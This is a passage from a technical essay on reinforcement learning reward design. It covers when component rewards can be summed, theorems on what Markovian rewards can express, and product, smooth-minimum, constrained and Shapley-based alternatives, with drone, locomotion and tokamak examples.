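How people valued gasoline and beef without risk did not predict their preference for balanced gambles. The correlation between an index of riskless additivity and an index of that preference was −0.03, though with only 18 people the estimate is imprecise. An earlier experiment by von Winterfeldt on student apartments gave a similar result. A sum described people's choices between apartments without risk, but their choices between gambles systematically violated the condition for a sum.

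Whether people prefer balanced or extreme gambles seems to depend on whether the outcomes are gains or losses. In *Measuring Multivariate Risk Preferences*, an experiment on health and wealth, people preferred balanced gambles for gains but extreme ones for losses. Many reward components in control, such as those for fuel use and crashes, are penalties, so people may combine them differently from bonuses. However, none of these experiments used a control task.

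Sums still predict people's overall judgements well. In the studies without risk that von Winterfeldt reviews, the correlations between the two were usually above 0.8 and often above 0.9. As an explanation, he mentions Dawes and Corrigan's 1974 argument that a sum approximates most preferences well if more of each attribute is always better and people's judgements are noisy. A high correlation, such as the courier company's 0.96, is therefore weak evidence that preferences are additive.

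The experiment also revealed a problem with measuring utilities. Participants first adjusted an amount until two prizes seemed equally good. In later comparisons built from those prizes, 51% to 67% of choices were for the side with the adjusted amount, and only 11% to 17% were for the other side. The comparisons in the table do not have this problem because participants did not set any amounts for them. But a designer who builds a utility function from people's statements of indifference should check it against their choices.

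### Expected returns or the returns of each flight

For an agent that acts over time, the designer must also decide when to apply the utility. Suppose a drone serves two districts, and the objective is the smaller of their two returns. One policy tosses a coin and delivers 10 parcels to the winning district and none to the other. A second policy always delivers 4 parcels to each.

| Policy | Returns of one flight | Expected returns | Smaller of the expected returns | Expected value of the smaller return |
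|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| Equal shares | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

Applying the utility to expected returns favours the coin toss, whereas taking the expected utility of each flight favours equal shares. The first approach suits a drone that flies every day to districts that care about their averages, and the second suits a drone that flies once with emergency supplies. The two approaches always agree when the utility is a weighted sum.

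### What one reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, worked out which objectives a single reward R(s,a) can express. Such a reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. They define a task as a ranking of all policies. A reward expresses the task if its expected returns rank the policies the same way, in the same environment and with the same discount.

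Their first theorem is about objectives that rank policies by k expected returns J_1, ..., J_k, one for each component reward. If some reward expresses such an objective, then so does w_1 R_1 + ... + w_k R_k for some real weights. So if no weighted sum expresses the objective, designers cannot fix this by choosing another formula for R(s,a).

Roughly, this is because the objective ranks policies with the same k expected returns equally, so they must also have the same expected return under R. Every expected return is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A linear function that can change only when at least one of k other linear functions changes must be a weighted sum of those functions, plus a constant.

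The theorem rules out four familiar kinds of objective, apart from some special cases.

| Objective | Rule for ranking policies | When one reward can express it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | Compare J_1, then use J_2 to break ties, and so on | Only if no two components give different, non-trivial rankings that aren't exact opposites |
| Fairness | Compare the smallest J_i | Only if one component's expected return is never above any other's, for every policy |
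| Thresholds | Count how many J_i reach their targets | Only if no target separates some policies from others |
| Constraint | Get J_1 up to c, then maximise J_2 | Only if both components rank policies identically, no policy gets J_1 above c, or every policy reaches c |

In the drone example, if the objective is the smaller of the two districts' expected returns, choosing the district by coin toss beats always serving the same one. If the objective is a weighted sum of those returns, the coin toss never beats both fixed choices. It ties with them when the weights are equal, and otherwise always serving the district with the larger weight scores higher.

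The result depends on requiring the reward to reproduce the whole ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate note that some reward always makes a chosen policy optimal if that policy has a fixed action in each state. For example, the reward could be 1 for that action and 0 for any other. But a designer would need to know the best action in every state to write this reward, and would then have little use for learning. Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex task, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

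The second theorem is about attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. A square-root utility expresses this preference, since √5 ≈ 2.24 while half of √11 is about 1.66. Taking the square root of the reward at each step does not give the same utility, because two steps of 4 points would give 2 + 2 = 4, while the square root of their total is about 2.83.

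If γ is at least 0.5 and two rewards put all possible sequences of states and actions in the same order, including sequences that a given environment never produces, their returns G_1 and G_2 satisfy G_1 = bG_2 + a, with b > 0. No other reward can therefore reproduce the square root or the other standard risk-averse utilities over all these sequences. In some environments a suitable reward exists, but finding it takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward may fail elsewhere.

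A designer can avoid this limit by including the total points so far in the state. Without discounting, the reward at each step can then be the increase in the square root of that total. Two steps of 4 points each give rewards of 2 and about 0.83, which add up to about 2.83, the square root of 8. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to a fixed set of states.

The third theorem concerns modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do and not only on what it does. For example, a drone may be told to keep enough charge to fly home, whether or not it goes there. For any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies as the modal task does. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the task's dependence on the environment makes no difference to the rankings. On a known map, the designer can list the combinations of position and charge from which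 the drone couldn't get home, and penalise them. If a new building blocks the route, the list becomes wrong.

### Is a single reward enough?

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising a single numerical reward is enough to explain intelligence and its associated abilities. They argued that this number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk, and that methods for multiple objectives solve special cases and seldom generalise.

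Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that the special case is the single reward, since a list of rewards can have length one. They made four main arguments:

- Linear weights cannot pick out every good compromise, and no single number can represent strict priority.
- An agent that learns about each reward separately can adapt almost at once when its goals change, while an agent that observes only the total has nothing to adapt with.
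- Animals have several drives that work on different time scales. Pain calls for an immediate response, for instance, while hunger can wait for hours or days.
- Building very capable systems around a single reward makes unsafe or unethical behaviour more likely.

Suppose the drone's only options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), where each pair gives the results for the two districts. With any weights that add up to 1, one of the lopsided options scores at least 5 and the equal split scores 4, so a weighted sum never picks the equal split. But if the drone may choose at random and only averages matter, tossing a coin between the lopsided options gives (5, 5), which is better for both districts than (4, 4). The argument about compromises is therefore strongest when the result of each individual flight matters.

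The argument about changing goals holds even for objectives that are sums. It is a reason to keep component values separate, so that a designer can re-score a policy under new weights. The argument about animals is less convincing as an objection to Silver and colleagues. Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution produced organisms with many drives by optimising a single objective, reproductive fitness. A single objective might therefore be enough to produce intelligence, even if one number cannot express everything people want from a controller.

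Skalse and Abate's theorems support what Silver and colleagues say about weighted combinations. They contradict what Silver and colleagues say about risk, unless the reward can depend on more than the current state and action or the designer tailors the reward to one environment.

### The axioms behind a single reward

The dispute is related to an older claim, Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. The textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) examined three definitions of a task and found that each includes tasks that no Markovian reward can express in some environments. It also gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a Markovian reward can express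 a given task and construct one if it can.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from a person's preferences between gambles over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. They prove that a Markovian reward can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

1. Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles, even if only to call them equally good.
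2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

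The first four axioms are the standard ones of expected utility. With the fifth, the utility of a step t followed by a history h takes the form u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where r is the reward and γ(t) is a discount that may differ from step to step. Without the fifth, one can still define a reward as the increase in utility at each step, but that reward may depend on the entire history.

The objectives discussed above break different axioms.

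| Objective | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|
| Goals that the person cannot compare | Completeness |
| The smaller of two expected returns | Independence |
| Strict priority | Continuity |
| The square root of the total reward | Temporal γ-indifference |

Maximizing the smaller of two districts' expected returns violates the independence axiom. Always serving one district and always serving the other are equally good under this objective, since both score 0. Independence would make a coin toss between them equally good too, but it scores 5. Some people consider the completeness axiom too strict. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means ruling out goals that are incomparable or have no common measure.

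The fifth axiom uses gambles to test whether an objective is a sum over time. In an example with γ = 1, a five-minute wait may come before a good flight or a bad one. One gamble gives either the good flight after the wait or the bad flight without it. The other gives either the bad flight after the wait or the good flight without it. The axiom requires indifference between the two gambles, which is additive independence with the wait and the rest of the flight as the two attributes.

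People tend to fail similar tests. Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, found that participants on average disliked gambles in which outcomes at different times were good together or bad together. *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion* explains that a sum over time also ties a person's aversion to risk to their willingness to move consumption between dates, so that one determines the other, which economists find implausible.

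The theorem of Bowling and colleagues covers more objectives than Skalse and Abate's because it lets the discount vary, while theirs assumes a constant one. An example is the risk-averse utility 1 − exp(−αG), with α > 0, where G is an undiscounted total of non-negative rewards. No reward with a constant discount of at least 0.5 can express this utility for all sequences. But setting r′(t) = 1 − exp(−αr(t)) and γ(t) = exp(−αr(t)) reproduces it exactly, because r′ + γ[1 − exp(−αG)] = 1 − exp(−α(r + G)).

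The five axioms guarantee that a single reward exists, but not that it can be split into a sum of labelled components. If the courier company's values of 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 1 are the rewards for each minute of flight, their discounted sum satisfies all five axioms, yet speed and safety still fail the gamble test. A designer who wants separate heads for speed and safety therefore has to run the gamble test as well as check the axioms.

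## What can replace the sum, and what happens to the labels?

A designer whose objective fails the gamble test can add components until a sum fits the objective, or combine the components another way. Either choice changes what a reader can learn from a label.

### Interaction terms

As noted earlier, an interaction term for flights that are both fast and safe makes the courier company's utility a sum. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no:

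U = 0.3·fast + 0.3·safe + 0.4·(fast and safe)

The third term gets its own label and value head. The component values again add up to what the agent maximises, and reward difference explanations work as before.

The other two labels now need more careful wording, because 0.3 is the worth of speed on an unsafe flight. Counting down from the best flight gives a different formula for the same utility:

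U = 1 − 0.7·slow − 0.7·unsafe + 0.4·(slow and unsafe)

Speed now appears to be worth 0.7, which is its value on a safe flight. Both formulas are exact, so a bar labelled "speed" means little unless the label also gives the reference flight. The number of interaction terms also grows quickly with the number of components. Nine components have 36 pairs and 502 groups of two or more.

### The product form

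Keeney and Raiffa's textbook offers a way to avoid writing all those terms. Suppose a person's preferences between gambles on any group of attributes stay the same whatever the fixed levels of the others. This is weaker than additive independence, and it means that the utility is either a sum or has the form

1 + kU = (1 + k·k_1·u_1) × ... × (1 + k·k_n·u_n)

Here u_i scores attribute i from 0 to 1, k_i is the utility when attribute i is at its best and the rest are at their worst, and the single constant k sets all the interactions. For the courier company, k_1 = k_2 = 0.3 and k ≈ 4.44. The goals are complements if k is positive, and each is worth less when the other is present if k is negative.

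A designer can still ask people about each u_i separately, so those labels remain testable. But the effective weight on speed now depends on safety. It is 0.3 multiplied by 1 on an unsafe flight and by 2.33 on a safe one.

### Why component values stop adding up

Suppose the drone's reward for each minute of flight is the courier company's utility. The table compares two policies over two minutes, without discounting.

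| Policy | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Value of speed | Value of safety | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | Fast and safe | Slow and unsafe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternating | Fast and unsafe | Slow and safe | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

Each component value is still well defined as the expected number of fast or safe minutes under a fixed policy. But the two policies have the same component values and different totals, so no formula that uses only those values can give the agent's objective. An interaction head would supply the missing information, which is whether speed and safety occur together. Without one, the designer has to train a separate value head on the combined reward, and the component heads only describe what will happen.

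### Products in locomotion

Simulated control tasks often use reward terms that designers can multiply instead of add. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, build their rewards from a function called tolerance, which returns 1 inside a target range and can fall smoothly towards 0 outside it. They note that averages and products of such terms both stay between 0 and 1. A robot that stands perfectly upright but doesn't move, scoring 1 for posture and 0 for speed, would earn 0.5 from an average but 0 from a product.

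MotrixLab's *3D Humanoid Robot*, a page of simulator documentation, defines the reward as the product of posture, speed, energy and gait. Gait is itself a product of five terms, so the reward has at least eight factors. If eight factors are each 0.9, their product is only 0.43.

A reader can still interpret each factor at a single step as a percentage. An energy score of 0.9 means the robot earns 10% less than it would with perfect energy use. That 10% could be 0.1 points or almost nothing, depending on the other factors. Taking logarithms would turn the product into a sum, but that can change what the agent prefers, as in the earlier gambles.

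Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, use a product to fix a common problem with penalties. Their four-legged robot earns task reward for moving at the commanded velocity, and penalties for such things as foot slip, joint torque and the wrong body height. If the penalties outweighed the task reward, the robot might abandon the task or end the episode early. They therefore use

reward = r_task · exp(0.02 · r_aux)

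where r_aux is the sum of the penalties and is never positive. The total stays positive, and progress on the task always increases it.

The penalties add up inside the exponent, so each one cuts the reward by its own percentage. A 20% cut removes 0.2 points when the task reward is 1 but only 0.02 when it is 0.1, so a penalty for foot slip has little effect when the robot is failing at its task. The printed constants seem doubtful, though, because a thigh or calf collision, with its weight of −0.02, would cut the reward by just 0.04%. Dividing r_aux by 0.02 instead of multiplying would make the cut 63%, which seems more plausible.

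Clipping is a simpler fix. The code in LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions* adds up weighted terms and can then replace a negative total with zero. It records each component before clipping. If tracking contributes 0.5 and torque contributes −0.8, the recorded components add up to −0.3 but the agent receives 0. Any further penalty at that step is recorded but doesn't change the agent's reward. A designer can make the components add up to the reward again by recording the 0.3 that clipping added as a component labelled "clipping".

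### Smooth minimums in plasma control

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to control the magnetic coils of TCV, a Swiss research tokamak (a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields). An agent had to keep the plasma's current, position and shape close to their targets at the same time. The researchers turned the error for each objective into a score between 0 and 1, then combined the scores with a weighted smooth maximum or a geometric mean. They chose these because the agent gains most by improving its worst score but still has a reason to improve the others.

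Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, give the formula for the smooth maximum of scores x_i with weights w_i:

S = Σ_i w_i x_i exp(αx_i) / Σ_i w_i exp(αx_i)

With α = 0, this is a weighted average. With a strongly negative α, it is close to the minimum, so the name "smooth maximum" is misleading here. Tracey and colleagues warn that such an α removes the incentive to improve any component but the worst.

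The formula can reverse that incentive. The slope of S with respect to x_i has the same sign as 1 + α(x_i − S), so with α = −5, improving any score more than 0.2 above S lowers the reward. The table shows this for two equally weighted scores, one for the plasma's shape and one for the position of an X-point, a place where the magnetic field in the plasma's cross-section is zero.

| Shape score | X-point score | Average | Smooth maximum, α = −5 | Minimum |
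|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.3 |
| 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.425 | 0.356 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.321 | 0.3 |

An agent that can't improve its X-point score therefore earns slightly more with a mediocre shape than with a perfect one.

One of Tracey and colleagues' experiments shows how closely such a reward ties its components together. The task was to form two X-points and bring them together. The researchers made the X-point score stricter, either from the start of training or in a second phase. The table gives average errors over five simulated training runs.

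| Training | Plasma current error | Shape error | X-point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.85% | 1.12 cm | 0.67 cm |
| Original reward, trained for longer | 0.50% | 0.72 cm | 0.54 cm |
| Stricter X-point score in second phase | 0.72% | 0.85 cm | 0.29 cm |
| Stricter X-point score from the start | 6.14% | 4.54 cm | 1.20 cm |

The stricter score helped an agent that could already do the task. When used from the start of training, it increased all three average errors, although the runs varied widely. Tracey and colleagues explain that the X-point score dominated the reward and hid progress on the shape, and that this progress might have helped the agent learn to control the X-points. The reversed incentive may have contributed, but they did not test that. In a sum, an improvement in shape would have raised the reward even if the X-point score was poor.

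Later plasma controllers kept this design. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) combines scores for the plasma's boundary, centre and X-point using a smooth maximum with α = −5. On the real DIII-D tokamak, the better controllers kept the shape within about 1.5 cm of its target and the centre within 1 cm, so any reversed incentive did not prevent good control. A tokamak task in *Wasserstein Policy Optimization* (2025) also uses a smooth maximum with a negative α. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a smooth maximum to emphasise poorly controlled variables, and penalises commands that would make a coil's current cross zero repeatedly.

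With a true minimum, the label of the lowest score identifies what limits the reward at that step. A smooth maximum S is a sum with one term for each score, but these terms explain the reward poorly because the worst component can contribute the most. In the last row of the first table, the poor X-point score contributes 0.29 points, almost all of the total, while the perfect shape score contributes 0.03.

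### Constraints and strict priority

A constraint sets a limit on one component instead of a price. The drone might have to fly as fast as possible with at most one unsafe flight in 1,000. A common method maximises

J_speed − λ(J_unsafe − 0.001)

where J_speed is the expected speed score and J_unsafe is the probability of an unsafe flight. The method raises λ while the drone exceeds the limit, and otherwise lowers it towards zero. Whenever λ is fixed, the agent maximises a weighted sum, so the component values add up as usual. Both labels remain readable, and the limit is in a unit that people understand. But the size of the safety bar depends on λ, which changes during training. If the drone stays well within the limit, λ can fall to zero and the safety bar disappears, even though the limit still applies.

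*Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* applies constraints to legged robots to reduce the work of designing many reward terms and tuning their weights. A soft constraint is closer to an ordinary reward component. *A Learning Framework for Diverse Legged Robot Locomotion Using Barrier-Based Style Rewards* (Kim, Lee and Park, 2024) uses a relaxed logarithmic barrier to keep quantities such as body height and foot clearance near a desired style. A logarithmic barrier falls steeply as a quantity nears its limit, and the relaxed version stays finite beyond it. Adding such a barrier to the other terms still gives a sum, so the robot can exceed the limit if the other terms increase enough to offset the penalty.

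If safety has strict priority over speed, each component keeps its own value head, and the explanation for choosing one action over another is the highest-priority component on which their values differ. Learned safety values almost never tie exactly, so speed would almost never affect the choice. If two actions have estimated safety values of 0.9901 and 0.9900, the difference may be only estimation error, yet it would decide between them. The designer must therefore choose a tolerance within which safety values count as equal, and an explanation should state that tolerance.

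### Utilities of returns need memory

Suppose the drone serving two districts is at the depot with one parcel left, and the objective is again the smaller of the two districts' totals for the flight.

| Delivered so far (A, B) | Smaller total if it goes to A | Smaller total if it goes to B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | B |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | A |

The drone's position and cargo are the same in both rows, so it can choose correctly only if it remembers what it has delivered. As with the square-root utility, the designer has to add the reward collected so far to the state, but here with a separate total for each component.

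The component values alone don't explain the choice. Going to A adds one delivery for A and none for B in both rows, so the bars are identical even though the best action changes. An explanation also has to show the past deliveries. Averages are not enough when chance is involved, as the coin toss between districts showed. The joint distribution that MD3QN learns is enough to calculate the expected utility of a fixed policy.

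### Mapping the values of separate channels

Some agents apply a non-linear function to each component's value and still maximise an ordinary sum. Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, split the reward into weighted channels and store each channel's value in a transformed form, such as its logarithm. This can make learning easier when rewards differ greatly in size. To choose an action, the agent reverses each transformation and adds up the results:

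Q(s,a) = Σ_j λ_j f_j⁻¹(Q̃_j(s,a))

Here Q̃_j is the stored value of channel j, f_j is its mapping, and λ_j is its weight.

Averaging mapped returns can give the wrong value. If an action returns 1 or 100 with equal chance, its value is 50.5, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 10. The method therefore averages new targets in ordinary units before updating the stored value. The mapping does not change what the agent is trying to maximise, and Fatemi and Tavakoli prove that the total converges to the usual optimal value when values are stored in a table and suitable conditions hold.

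Fatemi and Tavakoli also say that a single channel's value has no meaning of its own, such as that channel's expected return, but this seems too strong once learning has finished. All channels use the next action that is best for the sum, as in drQ, whose heads converge to the component values under the optimal policy. Their analysis shows that each channel follows this kind of update, plus an error that shrinks to zero. The channel values should therefore usually become meaningful too, although the paper's theorem covers only the total.

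Readers must reverse the mappings before they can interpret the heads' outputs as values. With natural logarithms, for example, outputs of 4.6 and 2.3 stand for values of about 100 and 10. The channels also may not correspond closely to types of event. Fatemi and Tavakoli use one channel for positive rewards and another for negative ones in their Atari agent, and they also suggest channels for small, medium and large rewards.

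### Dividing the credit

If a designer still wants one number per component, the Shapley value from game theory provides a rule for dividing a total that isn't a sum. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, use it to measure the contribution of state features, but the formula applies equally to components:

φ_i = Σ_C [|C|!(n − |C| − 1)!/n!] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

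Here, C runs over all groups of components that leave out i, |C| is the size of the group, n is the total number of components, and v(C) is the utility when only the components in C count as present. The formula averages the change in utility from adding component i over every possible order of adding the components.

For a fast and safe flight, speed adds 0.3 if it is added first and 0.7 if it is added second, an average of 0.5. Safety also gets 0.5, so the shares add up to 1. Each share is larger than the 0.3 that either component is worth alone because it includes half of the 0.4 interaction between them.

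These shares depend on the baseline, the flight that supplies the values of absent components. The calculation above uses a slow and unsafe flight as the baseline. The table gives the shares for the same fast and safe flight with other baselines. In the last two rows, the baseline is a random flight whose speed and safety are independent.

| Baseline | Utility of baseline | Speed's share | Safety's share |
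|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and unsafe flight | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow and safe flight | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Random flight: 50% fast, 50% safe | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Random flight: 50% fast, 90% safe | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.06 |

In each row, the shares add up to the difference between the flight's utility of 1 and the baseline's utility. Safety's share ranges from 0 to 0.5 across the rows, even though the flight and the utility are the same. When an explanation compares two actions, a natural baseline is the expected outcome of the rejected action. With this baseline, if the utility is a weighted sum, the Shapley shares equal the bars of a reward difference explanation.

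The calculation may also combine values that cannot occur together, such as the speed of one flight and the safety of another. Beechey and colleagues deal with the same problem for state features by filling in missing features with values that occur alongside the known ones.

They also warn against reading such shares as effects on behaviour. In one of their small grids, going north is the best action everywhere, so an agent that couldn't see its vertical position would act just as well. Yet the Shapley value of vertical position for the agent's Q-values is −0.5 in some states. Likewise, a share of 0.5 for speed describes how the company scores a finished flight, not how the drone would fly without the speed component.
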